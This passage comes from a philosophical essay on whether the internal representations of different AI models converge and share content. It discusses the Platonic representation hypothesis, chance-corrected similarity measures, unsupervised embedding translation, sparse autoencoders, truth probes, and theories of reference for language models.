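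The match was still slight. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, so on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. With 1,024 captioned images, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

They offered several reasons to expect convergence. A model that must perform many tasks has fewer ways of representing things that will work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best solution if there is one, and neural networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also derived convergence mathematically for an idealised world made up of separate events, each with exactly one picture and one description. In this world, a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random.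 For the networks they consider, training leads to responses whose inner product equals, up to a constant:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose a and b each occur in a tenth of all short periods. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in a hundredth of them. If they occur together in a twentieth, that is 5 times as often, and the natural logarithm of this ratio is about 1.6. Since every event has exactly one picture and one description, the ratio for two pictures is the same as the ratio for the corresponding descriptions. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on descriptions will therefore end up with the same geometry.

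Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a description of a total eclipse may leave out what it is like to watch one, and that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect models to match only as far as their inputs carry the same information. When they gave language models more detailed captions, the match with vision models improved.

### Colours, people and brains

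Huh and colleagues compared a standard colour space, in which distances reflect how different colours look to people, with two arrangements produced without any human judgements of colour. One came from language models, which had learned how colour words are used in text. The other came from how often colours occur together in a collection of small photographs. All three arrangements were roughly the same, which supports an earlier finding by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues that language models' distances between colours resemble people's.

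The text-only models resemble someone blind from birth who has learned that orange is more like red than like blue. If we compare contents by their place in a pattern, this person could share much of a sighted person's concept of orange. By Stich's causal standard, the two concepts are very different, as are Helen Keller's belief about the cat and a sighted person's. Supporters of either standard can accept the colour arrangements, so the arrangements do not help settle which standard is right.

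The comparison also concerns people's judgements of colour, not their brain activity. For brains, Huh and colleagues rely on earlier research in which artificial networks substantially matched biological responses. They suggest that brains and networks may be alike because both have to extract the structure in images, text and sound. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives three predictions from the Platonic hypothesis, assuming that brains also represent the underlying reality. Larger models should match brain recordings better than smaller ones, models trained on a wider range of tasks better than specialised ones, and models trained on several kinds of data better than models trained on one.

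If these predictions came true, they would show that the features that make models more alike also make them more like brains. They would not show that the models approach the structure of reality, because the models learn from text and photographs that people produced. A model could come to resemble a brain by learning how people sort things, whether or not that is the best way to sort them.

### Correcting for chance

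Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that some similarity scores rise with the size of the models even when the models have nothing in common. One cause is width. If a model has many units and researchers test it on relatively few items, even unrelated responses have a CKA well above 0. The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Models with 12 and 24 layers allow 288 comparisons, but models with 24 and 48 layers allow 1,152, so the best score is more likely to be high by chance.

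To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that each image goes with the wrong caption. They recalculate the score, including the search for the best layers, and repeat this many times to see how high chance alone can take it. They then choose a threshold that unrelated models would rarely exceed. The corrected score is:

(observed score − threshold) / (highest possible score − threshold)

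If the observed score does not exceed the threshold, the corrected score is 0. With a threshold of 0.20 and a maximum of 1, an observed score of 0.30 becomes (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images, as Huh and colleagues had. The correlation between linear CKA and language model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but found little evidence that they are converging on distances or overall geometry. They called this weaker claim the *Aristotelian* representation hypothesis.

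The figure of 0.85 means that neighbour overlap rises steadily as language models improve. It does not measure how large the overlap is, so two models could follow the trend perfectly and still have mostly different neighbours.

### Testing on millions of items

How close an item's nearest neighbour is depends on how many items there are to choose from. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a sports car might be a lorry, because the collection contains nothing more similar. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it may be a caption about a car of the same make.

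In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement holds in larger collections. They compared a vision model with a language model, using each item's 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10). The neighbour overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement under the same test. When Koepke and colleagues instead set k to one per cent of the collection, the overlap between the vision and language models remained stable as the collection grew. They concluded that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the finer details differently.

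A further test used photographs with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved the match between vision and language models, but the improvement levelled off between 100 and 250 words. The match reached 83 to 92 per cent of that between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA. Koepke and colleagues say the results differ because CKA mostly reflects the few broad ways in which responses vary, whereas RSA takes account of the order of all the distances.

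They also tested Huh and colleagues' prediction on newer language models. Models that did better than the strongest original model on tests of reasoning and general knowledge did not match the vision model more closely, contrary to the original trend. The trend partly continued when they measured how well models predict text and everyday situations. These results count against the idea that more capable models are always more alike, though the vision model stayed the same, which may have limited how closely the newer models could match it.

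Fine details matter a good deal for claims about content. If two systems both separate dogs from vehicles, we can reasonably say that they share a broad way of sorting things, but this doesn't show that their states for poodles match. Fodor and Lepore made a similar point about diamonds and zircons, which look alike but lead a shopper to act differently.

### A lattice of measures

Shi and colleagues think the studies disagree partly because some of their measures are stricter than others. Two models with exactly the same distances must also have the same order of distances and the same neighbours, but models with the same neighbours may have quite different distances. On this account, Huh and colleagues claimed the strongest kind of agreement, but their evidence mainly supported a much weaker kind.

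Shi and colleagues also object to the revisions. They argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction, which is applied to the best CKA score over all layers, can remove a real trend, because the level expected by chance rises with the number of directions in which a model's responses vary. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance and kept the original way of preparing the responses, the trend in CKA remained positive after correction. They conclude that whether models converge on overall geometry is still an open question. They also attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to the use of a fixed k, which compares the models over shorter distances as the collection grows.

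The last point does not really conflict with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion. A claim that two models agree closely has to hold over short distances too, and they chose a fixed k partly to test this. The dispute about CKA is more serious because a reasonable change in the calculation can reverse the result.

Another reason for caution is that good performance may not require a particular geometry. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simple kind of network that can show perfect convergence. Yet it contends that most of the network's best solutions are not Platonic, so convergence in this case must depend on which solution training finds. Shi and colleagues prove a related result for two simplified networks with different training objectives. Given enough data, the networks rank distances in the same order, but the distances themselves differ. *Representation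 Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers disagree about what the shared representation would be, and that the models alone are unlikely to explain how well they match, because the responses also depend on the test items.

### Why a match does not say what a state represents

Landau and Keren object to drawing conclusions about content from either the Platonic or the Aristotelian results. Measures of geometry can show that two models organise information in similar ways, but not what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Fodor's disjunction problem therefore remains. If cows and poorly lit horses trigger corresponding states in two models, a perfect match between the geometries does not establish whether either state means *cow* or *cow or poorly lit horse*.

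Gröger and colleagues correct for similarity that would arise between models even if their responses were unrelated. Landau and Keren take the results to show that the philosophical problem has practical consequences, since large models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. But accidental correlation is a different problem from the philosophical one. Even if the correction removed all of it, the question about cows and horses would remain, because the horses trigger the state reliably and not by chance.

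Their main objection is sound, but geometry still has a modest use. A traveller can learn from a bilingual friend that two foreign words are synonyms without learning what either means. Similarly, researchers might have good evidence that two states share a content before they know what that content is. They would need some reason to think that whatever gives the states their content is alike in both systems. A minimal theorist has such a reason if the geometry is a good guide to causal role. Anyone who thinks content depends on reference or history must also compare how the two systems relate to the world.

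In most studies, the researchers supply part of that comparison themselves by pairing responses to the same item, as Laakso and Cottrell did. For images and text, the pairing depends on a person who understood the caption and judged that it fitted the image. Gröger and colleagues treat the scores of shuffled pairs as chance level, which shows how much the scores depend on the pairing. A high score therefore means that two systems respond similarly to things we have already matched. To test whether structure alone is enough to match two systems, we have to do without the pairs.

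### Translation without paired texts

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with text embeddings. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings tend to have nearby vectors. Two models may give the same sentence completely different numbers. If we had both models' vectors for a large set of sentences, we could easily learn to translate from one to the other. Jha and colleagues instead gave their program, vec2vec, a million vectors from each of two models, with no text appearing in both sets.

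The program learns to send vectors from both models into a common space and back out again. Training combines several requirements:

- A second network tries to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the program learns to make this as hard as possible.
- A vector that goes from the first model's space to the second's and back should end up near where it started.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between vectors, so that two vectors that were close remain close.
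- A vector that goes into the common space and straight back to its own model's space should also come out almost unchanged.

To test the program, Jha and colleagues translated vectors for new texts and looked for the nearest genuine vector in the target space. A random guess among the 8,192 vectors there would almost never be right. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the nearest vector belonged to the same text. The second column gives the percentage when they used the original vector without translating it.

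| Models | Wikipedia-based texts, no translation | Wikipedia-based texts | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to Granite | 0% | 99% | 98% | 51% |
| E5 to GTR | 0% | 82% | 80% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For tweets there were only 800 vectors to choose from. The last row is a weak test, because GTE and Stella both developed from an earlier model called BERT, and their vectors were already similar enough to match without translation. The first row is much more impressive, because GTR and Granite have different origins and the program had never received vectors for the same text from both models.

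The method worked less well on medical records, which are very different from the training texts. It also did poorly with CLIP, a model trained partly on images. Translations to or from CLIP matched the right vector 0 to 72 per cent of the time, depending on the other model. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result. When they removed one of the main requirements, such as preserving similarities, the success rate for one pair of models fell from 91 per cent to 0.

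A simpler method suggests that the likeness between these models is quite plain. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, first sorts each model's vectors into clusters. He then looks for the pairing of clusters that makes the two tables of similarities agree best. If S<sup>A</sup> and S<sup>B</sup> are the tables, and π assigns a cluster in B to each cluster in A, the program looks for the π that gives the largest value of:

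Σ S<sup>A</sup><sub>ij</sub> × S<sup>B</sup><sub>π(i)π(j)</sub>

The program uses this rough pairing to work out a rotation that maps one space onto the other, then improves the rotation step by step. Dar reports that this method equals or exceeds vec2vec's results while using 60,000 vectors instead of 2 million. So for these models, rotating one arrangement of points is nearly enough to make it fit the other.

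### What the translators take for granted

These results are the best evidence so far that relations among a system's own states can be enough to match them with another system's states. This answers part of the worry about comparing everything at once, because the theorist who lacked a list of beliefs that Ana and Tom share might be able to work out the pairing just from how each person's beliefs relate to one another.

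But the models already had much in common before the test. Jha and colleagues assume that both sets of vectors come from text in the same language, and for training they drew both sets from the same collection. If one set had come only from recipes and the other only from law reports, the two clouds of points would probably have had different shapes. The models had also learned from texts that people wrote about the same world. A philosopher who requires shared reference or a shared history can say that this common background explains why the patterns match. The program did not use the background directly, but it may still have depended on it.

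Jha and colleagues also use pairs to score translations, counting a translation as correct if it lands nearest to the other model's vector for the *same text*. Imagine two embedding models, one trained on Earth and the other on Twin Earth in 1750. Their training texts would be word for word the same, so a translator would match the vectors for "water is wet" perfectly. On a minimal theory, the translation would be correct. On a theory that requires shared reference, it would be incorrect, because it would match a sentence about H2O with one about XYZ. The translator's score would be the same whichever theory is true, so experiments of this kind cannot decide between them.

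Dar conjectures that the similarities between clusters contain enough information to determine a unique pairing. This may be true for large collections of text, but it need not be true in general, because a symmetrical pattern such as a square can be matched to itself in several ways. If the corners stand for north, east, south and west, pairing each direction with the next one clockwise preserves every distance, even though every direction is paired with the wrong one.

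Extra information usually breaks such ties. If the systems also represent penguins, and penguins are closest to south in both, the sailor's pairing no longer works. A defender of a minimal theory can therefore say that real minds and models contain too many connections to have a large symmetry. This reply is good for systems that do have many connections, such as language models. It is weaker for a small part of a system, such as the colours in a patch of visual cortex, and weaker still if the systems differ slightly, because a wrong pairing may then fit almost as well as the right one, or even better.

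### Similar geometry and similar use

A minimal theory requires two states to have similar causal roles, and matching geometry is only a rough guide to that. Two people might represent snakes as equally close to lizards and equally far from birds, yet one runs from snakes and the other keeps them as pets. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite recent work in which models behaved alike although their internal representations did not match.

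*Model stitching* tests causal role more directly. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another by training a small connecting layer between them. If the combined network performs well, the later layers can use what the early layers produce. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi found that they could join a vision model trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places and still get good results. The early layers were easier to exchange than the later ones. Luca Moschella and colleagues later joined text models without training a connecting layer. They described each text by its similarity to a set of reference texts, which let them combine the first part of a model trained on English with the last part of one trained on French.

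Successfully joining two systems is better evidence for a minimal theory than a high CKA score, because it shows that a state from one system can function in place of a state in the other. But if researchers train the connecting layer, some of the success may come from that layer translating between the systems.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

The comparisons so far have concerned whole arrangements of responses. But to say that two language models both represent the Golden Gate Bridge, we need to pick out a particular vehicle in each. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* why single units are often poor candidates. Many researchers think that large models store information *in superposition*, so that each item corresponds to a direction in the space of activity instead of to one unit. A model can have many more such directions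 than units, provided that only a few are in use at any time. For example, three arrows drawn from the centre of a page at equal angles share only two dimensions, but if only one arrow is ever active, we can always tell which.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network that researchers train to find these directions. It takes a vector x of the model's activity and calculates a longer list of numbers, f, most of which are 0. It then tries to rebuild x from f. Training typically reduces a quantity like this:

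‖x − x̂‖² + λΣf<sub>i</sub>

Here x̂ is the rebuilt vector, and none of the numbers f<sub>i</sub> is negative. The first term measures how badly the network has rebuilt x, and the second penalises the network for making many of the numbers large. A higher λ forces the network to use fewer of them. Each position in the list is a *feature*, and researchers guess what it represents by looking at the texts that make it active.

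The word "feature" can cause confusion because, as Williams and colleagues point out, people use it both for a component of a model and for whatever the component represents. In the first sense a feature is a vehicle, and in the second it is part of a content. Features in two models could match as vehicles, in that the same texts activate them, but may or may not represent the same thing.

A simple way to match features across two models is to run both on the same texts and pair features that become active together. Suppose one feature responds to texts 1, 2 and 5, and a feature in the other model responds to texts 1, 2, 5 and 6. Three of the four texts that activate either feature activate both, so the overlap is 0.75. We could then compare the geometry of the paired features by checking whether features that are close in one model have partners that are close in the other. Huh and colleagues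 report that Amil Dravid and colleagues found similar matches between single units in different vision models. These units, called "Rosetta Neurons", respond to the same patterns.

This procedure uses the same texts to pair the features, so it has the same limitation as RSA. It also has a second limitation, because the number of features depends on the researcher's choices. A small autoencoder may find one feature for dogs, while a larger one applied to the same model finds separate features for poodles, terriers and so on, which researchers call *feature splitting*. If we use the small autoencoder on one model and the large one on another, the dog feature will have no single match, even if the models are identical. A failure to match may therefore result from the autoencoders rather than the models.

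Some researchers regard feature splitting as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues doubt that there must be one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study both organs and cells without asking which are the real parts of an animal. If Williams and colleagues are right, two models may match at one level of detail but not at another, as Koepke and colleagues found for whole geometries. Researchers who claim that two models share a feature should therefore state the level at which they compared them.

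### Similarity and truth

Even a perfect match might not be enough for content. A belief is true or false, and a desire is satisfied or not. Anne Jaap Jacobson argues on The Brains Blog that similarity cannot account for this because it comes in degrees. She suggests that neuroscientists use "representation" in an older sense, in which a paint sample can represent the colour of a room without being *about* the room. She adds that one sample can be a sample of indefinitely many things. A square of blue cloth might stand for the colour, the fabric or the shape.

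"The bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" share nearly all their words and concern the same bridge, so an embedding model might well give them nearby vectors, even though they cannot both be true. A small distance between two vectors is therefore not enough to establish whether the texts agree.

A commenter on Jacobson's post replies that similarity can at least provide conditions of *accuracy*. A toddler's wooden aeroplane is less accurate than a hobbyist's scale model of the same kind of plane. How accurate a model has to be depends on its use, and there is no exact point at which it becomes false. Much of perception may work like this. If Ana sees a cup as slightly nearer than it is, her visual state is fairly accurate, and may be accurate enough for her to pick it up.

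The reply works better for perception than for beliefs such as the belief that there is no greatest prime number, which do not seem to be more or less accurate. As the commenter acknowledges, it also requires the representation to have a definite target. The wooden toy is a poor model of a jet and a better model of a glider, so we cannot judge its accuracy until we know which it is meant to be. RSA and CKA compare two systems with each other, but neither measure identifies what either system represents. Two maps of an island can agree in every detail because one mapmaker copied the other, and both can be wrong about where the harbour is, but we have to know which island they are maps of to say so.

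## What AI representations are about

Suppose Earth and Twin Earth each train a language model in 1750, when their texts are word for word the same. Both teams of engineers start from the same random numbers and use the texts in the same order, so the two models end up with identical *weights*, the numbers that determine how a network responds to its input. Given the words "Water is", both models compute the same vectors and predict the same next word. But the Earth model's texts were written by people who drank H2O, and the Twin Earth model's by people who drank XYZ.

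Two AI models each enter an internal state when they process the word "water". Theories of content disagree about whether these states have the same content.

| What fixes content, according to the theory | Do the two states share a content? |
|---|---|
| Causal role | Yes, because their roles are the same |
| Correspondence with the structure of the world | Yes, if correspondence is enough, because H2O and XYZ fit the pattern equally well |
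| Reference inherited from the people who wrote the texts | No, because one state is about H2O and the other about XYZ |
| Functions acquired in training | It depends on what the training rewarded |
| The speaker's intentions | No, because neither model means anything by "water" |

An engineer given the two models as unlabelled files could not tell them apart, because the files would contain the same numbers. If models inherit reference, she would have to find out where the texts came from to know what the models' states are about. The photograph of Judy is similar, since nobody can tell just by looking at it that it doesn't show her twin.

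### Structures that a model uses

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a well-known reason for doubting that a model trained only on text can represent anything else. Two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It can reply plausibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way of connecting the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think that text-only models are in the same position. (Many current systems also take in images or operate other software, but most of this debate concerns text.)

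Some philosophers reply that patterns in language reflect patterns in the world, so a system that learns the patterns in language can represent those in the world. For example, the distances between colours in language models resemble those in people. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark also found directions in language models along which activity follows the order of historical events. However, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) argues that correspondence is not enough for representation, because almost any structure corresponds to many others. A match between a model and the world might be a coincidence, or it might be a by-product if the model uses only patterns in how people write about colours and those patterns happen to reflect how colours look.

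On Williams's account, a correspondence can give states their content only if the system *exploits* it. In a rat's brain, each place cell is most active in a particular location, and the cells for neighbouring locations have strong connections. On several models of route-planning, the brain uses these connections to find a short path before the rat moves. Exploitation requires two things:

- *Causal sensitivity.* The relations among the internal states must affect later processing. Slight differences in the colours of a person's neurons might correspond to something outside her, but nothing in her brain responds to them.
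- *Success relevance.* The system must succeed at its tasks because of the correspondence. Distances among the states of a frog's brain might match distances among asteroids, but that would not help to explain how the frog catches flies.

Williams argues that a text-only model could meet both conditions, because an accurate map of the world may help it produce the right words. This is a good answer to the claim that such models cannot represent the world. But it does not settle which liquid the Earth model's state is about, since H2O and XYZ have the same relations to rain, thirst and lakes, and both models succeed equally well. Only a model's texts connect it with one liquid rather than the other.

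### Reference inherited from people

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that texts can provide the connection. In their example, which resembles Kripke's story about Gödel, a student's only belief about Peano is that he proved arithmetic incomplete, a false claim she read on an unreliable website. She can still talk about Peano because she learned his name from people who use it for him. A model's inputs likewise have what Mandelkern and Linzen call "particular histories of meaningful use". On this view, the Earth model's "water" refers to H2O because the people who wrote its input texts used the word to refer to H2O.

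Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, had already defended a similar approach. They imagine a program called SmartCredit that gives a loan applicant a score of 550. She asks what makes this number a measure of her creditworthiness, but she cannot find the answer in a diagram of the network's 150,000 connections. They compare looking inside the network for the answer to examining the threads of a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable. A bill's value depends on how people use it, and Cappelen and Dever think the content of a system's states similarly depends on its surroundings and on the people it is connected with. They propose that a system can refer to the main causal source of a set of information it received in training.

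One objection, suggested by Kripke's example of an aardvark called Napoleon, is that a speaker must intend to continue a chain, and a model may have no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since few people could report having it, and that they know of no clear argument that models lack it. Cappelen and Dever would say that theories of reference should not assume that every system works like a human being. Neither reply explains what distinguishes continuing a chain from starting a new one. In a model, the difference might be whether what it learned from texts about the emperor still controls how it uses "Napoleon".

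Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a different problem in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has only one vector for the name. So either the name has no main source, or it always refers to the most famous bearer, even when the model is telling a bank customer called Muhammad his credit score. But as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, only a word's *initial* vector is the same in every text, and each layer of the network updates it using the words that came before. The model's state for "Muhammad" can therefore differ between a message about a loan and an article about boxing. We still need to explain what makes the state in the loan message be about the customer.

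In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that models can inherit reference, but argues that a chain of past uses does not explain how a model uses a word now. A competent speaker connects "Paris" with France in one conversation and with the Louvre in another, and does not confuse the French city with Paris, Texas. Rhee calls this organised set of distinctions, inferences and corrections a *referential profile*. Human writing contains many traces of such profiles. Rhee proposes that training turns these traces into stable relations among a model's weights and vectors, and that a prompt's context then activates the relevant ones.

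The proposal explains why we would hardly say that a program inserting "Paris" at random was referring to Paris. Inheritance alone does not explain this, because the program would also have got the word from people who used it for the city. But the profiles do not replace the chain, because the models on Earth and Twin Earth have exactly the same profile for "water". The profiles also bring back the problem of how much similarity is enough. Rhee says that people with different profiles can communicate if the profiles overlap enough. This seems right for a single conversation, but a threshold for overlap would not sort models into types, just as a threshold for shared beliefs does not sort people into types.

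### Functions acquired in training

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a state is about the world only if it carries information about the world through a causal relation and has acquired the function of carrying that information. They think text-only models can meet the first requirement through the people who wrote the texts. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we learned of it from others, and a model is connected to the world through other people in the same way.

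Adding images or other sensory data to a model's training does not by itself explain how the model's states come to be about anything outside the data. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network then learns to continue the recordings, for example by predicting the next five seconds from what came before. Its states for words would have rich connections with sights, sounds and movements, but the network would have dealt only with recordings, just as a language model deals only with text.

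The second requirement allows for error, as teleosemantics generally does. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word. Training makes the word that actually came next more probable, even if the sentence is false, so this stage gives the model the function of predicting text. Many models then go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide further training. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the function of producing true statements, so a false answer fails by the standard of the model's training. They add that a prompt can temporarily give even a model that has only been pretrained a function that involves the world, for example by showing it how to match the names of colours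 with their numerical codes.

If we add human feedback to the case of the two planets, raters on Earth will reward "Water puts out fires" because it is true of H2O, and raters on Twin Earth will reward it because it is true of XYZ. The weights will stay identical, and it is not obvious that the functions will differ. The kind of liquid makes no difference to the training, just as the kind of insect made no difference to selection in the case of the two frogs. We can say that the functions differ only by relying on what the raters' word "water" refers to, so here the theory depends on inherited reference.

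The raters can also be wrong. If most of them believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will reinforce that answer. A critic could conclude that the model's function is to say what raters approve of, whether or not it is true. A defender can reply that a mechanism may have a function it often fails to perform, and that raters usually approve of true answers because they are true. This reply is convincing for subjects the raters know well. When they are mostly guessing, or prefer confident answers to accurate ones, approval explains the results of training better than truth does.

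*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks the more general question of what we gain by showing that a model's states refer to things, if this is not meant as evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately leave understanding aside, with good reason. Some neurons in the visual system represent edges, but nobody thinks they understand what an edge is. We can therefore ask whether two states represent the same thing without first deciding whether their owners understand it.

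### Whether models need intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think none of these relations gives meaning to what a model writes. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the right ones. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see it is a cricket bat. What she said still seems false, which suggests that her intention determined what she meant by "bat".

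These intentions need not be conscious. Sita means the animal because her concept of the animal, not her concept of the sports equipment, led her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even unconscious intentions of this kind. They argue that training teaches a model which pieces of text go together, and that the same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so nothing about its vectors marks them as standing for words. They accept that people can learn from a model's answers, but they compare those answers to a trail in the sand that an ant has accidentally made in the shape of a sentence. Readers give the trail a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it.

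Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard may be easier to meet than they suppose. If a model has one state for the animal and another for the equipment, and the first leads it to write "bat", the model has something much like Sita's unspoken intention. The two would answer that the states are not *about* animals or equipment. But the other theories try to explain what makes a state about something, so the lack of intentions is not an independent reason to reject those theories.

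Some philosophers suggest that logical words, at least, could get their meaning from their role, as Block's symbol \* does. A model that handles "and" correctly would then mean *and* by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical switch can follow the same pattern, outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1, and that its inputs may just be high and low voltages. The pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if the things it joins can be true or false. This is a sound objection to interpreting one word in isolation, but it leaves open whether the sentences on either side of "and" get their content in some other way.

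Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use a more extreme version of the two-planet case. Suppose the people who wrote a model's texts had spoken English\*, a language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. The model would have learned the same weights and produced the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that its outputs do not depend on what the texts mean, and so do not preserve that meaning as a photocopy does. But a photocopier would also make the same copy of a page whether the page was in English or English\*, and they agree that a photocopy of a meaningful book is meaningful. The important difference is that a language model composes new sentences instead of repeating existing ones. The sceptics need to show that composing sentences in this way cannot pass on the meanings of words without an intention to do so.

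### What a probe can find

To apply any of these theories to a real model, researchers must find states that might represent something. They often use a *probe*, a small separate program trained to predict a fact from the model's internal activity. A simple probe multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results. For two units with activities of 3 and 1 and weights of 2 and −1, the total is 6 − 1 = 5. The probe might output "true" when the total is above 0 and "false" otherwise.

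In a study that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. They then trained probes to predict from the model's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the model's states carry information about the board, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information.

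Other researchers have looked for states that represent truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that a probe could separate true statements from false ones, and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that such probes did not generalise well. One possible reason is that truth often correlates with other properties, as the table illustrates.

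| Statement | True? | Do the two place names often occur together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes |
| Lagos is the capital of France | No | No |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | No | Yes |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Yes | Less often |

A probe trained only on statements like the first two could succeed by detecting which names often occur together. It would give the wrong answer about Sydney, and perhaps about Canberra. To support the label "represents truth", researchers need to include cases like the last two, where how often the names occur together is a poor guide to whether the statement is true.

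### Harding's criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria in 2023 for deciding whether a state in a language model represents a property. Applied to truth, they are roughly these:

- *Information.* It must be possible to tell from the state whether a statement is true.
- *Use.* The model must use this information in performing its task.
- *Misrepresentation.* The state must be able to get things wrong, for example by marking a false statement as true and leading the model to treat it as true.

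Probes provide evidence for the first criterion. To test the second, researchers intervene on the state and see whether the model's performance changes. If pushing the state towards "true" makes the model treat a false statement as true, they also have evidence for the third.

Interventions can also be misleading. In one method, researchers find the direction in a model's activity that best predicts a property, remove it, and repeat until simple probes can no longer detect the property. Williams and colleagues report Harding's criticism that this method cannot distinguish the content researchers have in mind from other content that occurs with it. If truth and familiarity overlap in the model's activity, removing one may damage the other, so a drop in performance would not show which of them the model was using.

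In a 2024 experiment, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a question about the capital of France with its answer, and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, a model added a vector to its state that changed its likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then intervened by adding the same vector while the model was processing other prompts. A state that would have led to "China" now led to "Beijing", and one that would have led to "Somalia" now led to "Mogadishu". The intervention often raised the right city's rank among the possible answers without putting it first, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

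These results are evidence that the model uses a relation between its states for countries and its states for cities. They do not show whether that relation stands for *being the capital of* or for some pattern in how people write the names. To find out, Williams suggests adjusting a model's states to fit the real capitals more closely, and separately adjusting them to fit the most common pairings of names, such as Australia with Sydney. If the model relies on a map of the real world, the first change should improve its performance more.

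That test requires a standard of good performance. Harding lets researchers choose the task on which they judge the model. Williams thinks that the model's training determines its task, so a purely pretrained model succeeds when it predicts likely text, even if the text is false. A team led by Yida Chen found that pushing models' states away from a city's real coordinates made the models worse at naming the city's country. Williams argues that the team should have judged the models' answers by probability instead of accuracy, because the models had only learned to predict text. If researchers may choose the task, what a state represents may depend partly on their interests, much as in Egan's account of vision.

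Cappelen and Dever make a more basic objection, that much work on interpreting networks looks for content in the wrong place, as if a closer look at a dollar bill would reveal its value. This applies to anyone who tries to determine content from weights alone. But they accept that a system's internal state may help determine content. Even if a state gets its content from outside the system, we need probes and interventions to find out which state has that content and what the state does.

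### Applying a label to a second model

Suppose a researcher finds a state in one model that meets all three criteria for representing truth, and wants to say that a state in a second model represents truth too. She cannot reuse her probe, because the second model may have a different number of units and will have learned different weights. She can train a new probe on the same statements, but even if both probes are 95 per cent accurate, one may be detecting truth and the other familiarity. What else she must show depends on her theory of content.

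| What fixes content | What she must show about a second model | What she must show about the same model after more training |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Its state affects later states and outputs in the same way | The state still has those effects |
| Exploited structure | Its states match the same part of the world, and the match helps it succeed | The match still helps, by whatever standard of success now applies |
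| Inherited reference | Its texts come from people who used the words for the same things | The new texts have not changed what the words refer to |
| Functions acquired in training | Its training gave the state the same function | The new training has not given the state a different function |
| The speaker's intentions | It has intentions of the right kind | The same |

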